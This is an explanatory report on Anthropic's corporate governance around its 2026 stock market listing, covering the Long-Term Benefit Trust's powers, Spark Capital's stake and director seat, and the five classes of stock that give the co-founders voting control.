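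Some readers of the post thought "powerless" was too strong. One argued that the Trust had real power unless a simple majority of stockholders could override it, and Anthropic's account seemed to rule that out. Part of the argument was about OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Stein-Perlman's supporters thought this showed how little power a board's formal authority could give it. The critic replied that the dismissal might have succeeded if events had gone slightly differently.

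Another reader suggested that Anthropic was keeping the terms private because they gave the trustees a lot of control, which investors might not have liked after the turmoil at OpenAI. But the largest investors had presumably seen the terms before investing, so this explanation is weaker than it first seems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic engineer whom Vox had interviewed, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more.

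The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained the next month eased some of his concerns. Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required a special stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the Trust had chosen two, its appointees could block a change by both voting against it. Stein-Perlman called the lack of bad surprises a small point in Anthropic's favor.

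Stein-Perlman had also worried about a clause that let Anthropic and long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees break its rules, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so somebody else needs that right. He later said he had been told that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not confirmed this.

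The trust agreement remained private. In October 2026 loops found no provision in the latest charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that this failsafe must be in the trust agreement. The voting agreement might also have limited whom the Trust could appoint. Outsiders who had read only the charter therefore could not know how independent the Trust was.

Anthropic's stock market filing later that month made the danger from large investors look smaller, because the company's strategic business partners, the investors most like Amazon and Google in Stein-Perlman's example, mostly held non-voting shares. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders could overrule the Trust with employees' support. If so, Spark and other outside investors have little chance of dismantling the Trust on their own, but the Trust is a weak check on the founders when employees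 agree with them.

Mowshowitz also doubted the trustees' expertise, and thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Anthropic sends trustees reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it, but trustees without technical training would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a report should worry them.

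## The stake and the seat after the 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion, according to Dina. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on their second.

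Reports of Anthropic's total value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count its shares differently. VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big* (2026), a Reuters report, valued the company at the end of the first day at $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. At the offer price, the same counts give about $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

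### The value of Spark's stake

Forbes valued Spark's stake at about $3 billion in May 2026, and the Wall Street Journal put it at about $7 billion in July. Between the two reports, Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion.

The two figures are consistent, so Spark seems to have held about the same number of shares throughout, although rounding could hide a small purchase or sale. Of the $965 billion, $65 billion was new money, so the existing shares were worth $900 billion. A $3 billion stake that grew in line with them would have reached $7.1 billion.

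Coverage of the listing was vaguer about the value of Spark's stake. 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, included Spark among the venture firms whose stakes would be worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. Reuters named Spark one of the biggest winners relative to the money invested, but gave no dollar value.

As a rough estimate, if Spark neither bought nor sold after July, its holding would have fallen to about 0.67%, because the shares Anthropic issued in November made up nearly 8% of the enlarged company. At $83 a share, that holding would be worth around $10 billion, more than the $7.3 billion Spark had received from all the investments it had closed out by the end of 2025.

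| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Spark's stake | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.55 billion to $5 billion | $75 million | 1.5% to 1.65% |
| May 2026 (Forbes) | $380 billion | $3 billion | 0.79% |
| July 2026 (Wall Street Journal) | $965 billion | $7 billion | 0.73% |
| November 2026 (estimate) | $1.5 trillion | about $10 billion | about 0.67% |

Spark's percentage fell because Anthropic kept issuing shares to new investors and employees, but this dilution should have reduced it further than it did. Forge's prices imply that Anthropic had about 405 million shares after the Series C and 1.1 billion by March 2025, when it raised money at $61.5 billion. An investor who kept its 2023 shares would have dropped from 1.65% to about 0.6%. At $380 billion, Spark's original shares would then have been worth no more than $2.3 billion, well below the $3 billion figure in Forbes.

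Either Forbes's figure was too high or Spark bought more shares after 2023. Early investors often have the right to buy into later rounds, and the reported returns also suggest later purchases. 金融界 singled out Menlo Ventures for a stake worth about 21 times what it had paid. If Spark had turned $75 million into $10 billion, a return of more than 130 times, 金融界 would presumably have singled out Spark instead. Spark's total return on Anthropic is probably lower than 130 times, but there is too little information to calculate it.

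The $83 offer price can't be compared directly with the $11.23 Spark paid, because Anthropic has evidently split its stock since the Series C, giving holders several new shares for each old one. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they own four times as many shares as the whole company had after the Series C.

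### Other venture investors

Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price, two and a half times the estimate for Spark. Menlo had chosen not to lead the Series C but ended up with a much larger stake than Spark, which led it.

Both firms also put in far more money. VCCircle reports that Menlo invested over $1 billion, helped by a $750 million special-purpose vehicle, a fund raised for a single investment. Lightspeed invested more than $3 billion, so its stake was worth at most about eight times its cost. It bought most of its shares later than Spark and at higher prices.

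The same report puts Menlo's stake at nearly 1.5% of Anthropic and Lightspeed's at over 2%, which is hard to reconcile with two stakes of equal value. The most likely explanation is that the sources counted shares differently, since $25 billion is about 1.6% of the fully diluted company but 2.3% of existing shares.

Bessemer Venture Partners held a stake worth about $10 billion, roughly the same as Spark's. These holdings are small next to those of Anthropic's business partners Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% after the offering, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Each of the seven co-founders held shares worth about $20 billion, about twice the value of Spark's stake.

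### Whether Spark has sold

Existing holders sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion, in the offering. Anthropic did not name the sellers when it announced the price. Even if Spark had sold nearly all of those shares, it would have kept about four-fifths of its estimated stake.

The banks running a stock market listing usually ask existing shareholders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell more shares for a set period, often about six months. A lock-up would normally cover a firm like Spark, but it is unclear what terms Spark agreed to or when they end. Because Razavi sees confidential information as a director, Spark would normally trade only when Anthropic allows insiders to, even after the lock-up ends.

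Spark may not want to sell quickly. The Information reported that at least four venture firms were in line to make 10 times their money or more, and its headline described Anthropic's venture investors as not letting go. Spark could also reduce its stake without selling by distributing shares to its limited partners, who would then decide when to sell.

Until one of these things happens, the gain is unrealized. The share price moved sharply in two days. Some hedge funds paid $111.50 when trading opened, and by the next evening their shares had lost a fifth of their value.

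### The five classes of stock

Anthropic changed its voting rules for the listing. In its October 2026 registration statement, it described five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
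| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Spark presumably holds Class A, since Class N is mainly for business partners. If so, it probably has no more than about 1% of the general vote.

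Class N shares generally become Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer, so such a buyer could vote Amazon's shares even though Amazon can't. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million of these non-voting shares, or roughly 5% of all the company's stock, according to Lichtenberg.

Class T has had only one share since September 2026, when Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares without changing the Trust's powers. Lichtenberg notes that the share has no expiry date.

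Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Normally they would lose most of their votes by doing so, but Class F lets them keep control. They also vote their own Class A shares, so their actual majority is larger than 50.1%.

Most of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they don't, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, and outside investors could then decide the result. Class F ends once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

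Employees' Class E stock is the least clear of the five classes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as carrying a vote on "specified protections," which suggests a power to approve or block changes to particular rules. The stock gives employees no general say in running the company.

### Razavi's seat

Before the listing, three groups chose Anthropic's seven directors. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi, and the Trust elected the other four, as loops described in early October. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights such as the liquidation preference on Spark's shares.

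The investors' separate right to elect a director appears to have ended at the listing. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that the Trust still elects four directors, one of them subject to an additional approval, and that the general vote now elects the other three, which leaves no seat for investors to fill by themselves. This matches the registration statement, in which Anthropic gave Class F 50.1% of the vote for every director the Trust doesn't choose. Companies commonly convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public, which usually ends the preferred stock's special rights.

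The founders can therefore decide who holds all three of those seats, including Razavi's. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect" the election of directors. Razavi could lose her seat if the founders opposed her, even if Spark and the other early investors all supported her. If the founders wanted her to stay, the other stockholders could not remove her through an ordinary vote.

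Razavi was still on the board when trading began, according to Reuters, but the terms on which she stays are less clear. She presumably faces election at Anthropic's first annual meeting as a public company, since KSL reports that directors will serve three-year terms only after Class F ends. There is no clear evidence that the founders promised early investors they would support her, though they might have.

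Daniela Amodei also influences who joins the board, because she sits on Anthropic's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq usually requires directors independent of management to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies where one holder controls the election of most directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, and it used the exemption to put her on the committee. Such a committee normally recommends candidates, so she would probably have a say in whether Razavi stands again.

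Razavi's vote and duties have not changed, but her position is weaker. Before the listing, other investors could keep her in office even if she had angered the founders. If she now opposed the Amodeis in a close vote, she would be opposing two of the seven people who can decide whether she keeps her seat.

Anthropic needed its stockholders' approval to make these changes. The Information described the plan in August 2026 in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company was asking stockholders to approve it by September. Spark's vote is not public. Spark had reason to agree, because the listing would make its shares much easier to sell and it had few votes to lose.

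### Whether the founders can overrule the Trust

The founders' 50.1% doesn't extend to the Trust's four directors, so Class F alone doesn't give them control of the board. But Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees joined them.

The summary on the cover of the registration statement is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The founders would need other votes to change the Trust's powers, and Class E gives employees a vote on certain matters. If those matters include the Trust's powers, the founders and employees together might be able to weaken or abolish the Trust. But the cover doesn't list the matters or give the majorities required.

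The charter before the listing seemed to protect the Trust better. According to loops, converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholders. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees must have gained their power through the new charter or through the Trust's own agreement, which was still private in early October.

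The Trust acts mainly by choosing directors, so the founders and employees would have to take that power away to overrule it. Employees who joined Anthropic because of its safety work might refuse to support such a drastic step, but they work for the founders and many own stock, so they are not a very independent check.

The Trust should become stronger as founders leave. Once Class F ends, Class A holders will elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose. But the board will then split into three groups, with only one up for election each year, so a new majority of stockholders would need several years to replace all of those directors.

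### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for Class F is that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as KSL quotes from the filing. Once the co-founders have gone, the staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover. Anthropic has long warned about powerful AI falling into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals, and a buyer that gained control of the company would also control its models. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Trust. If someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit rules.

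These are good reasons to limit outside investors' power, but they don't fully explain why the founders needed a majority of the general vote, since the Trust could already choose most of the board. The best case for Class F is that stockholders also vote on matters other than directors, including most mergers. A bidder could otherwise try to win Class A holders' votes by offering them a high price, but Class F lets the founders, if united, block any sale that needs stockholder approval.

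The arrangement also relies heavily on the judgment of the founders, who, unlike the trustees, have a large financial interest in the company. Their pledges to give away most of their stock reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it, since they may still want the donated shares to be worth as much as possible.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control didn't necessarily cause the better returns, since founders of especially promising companies can probably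 demand more votes when investors are eager to buy the shares.
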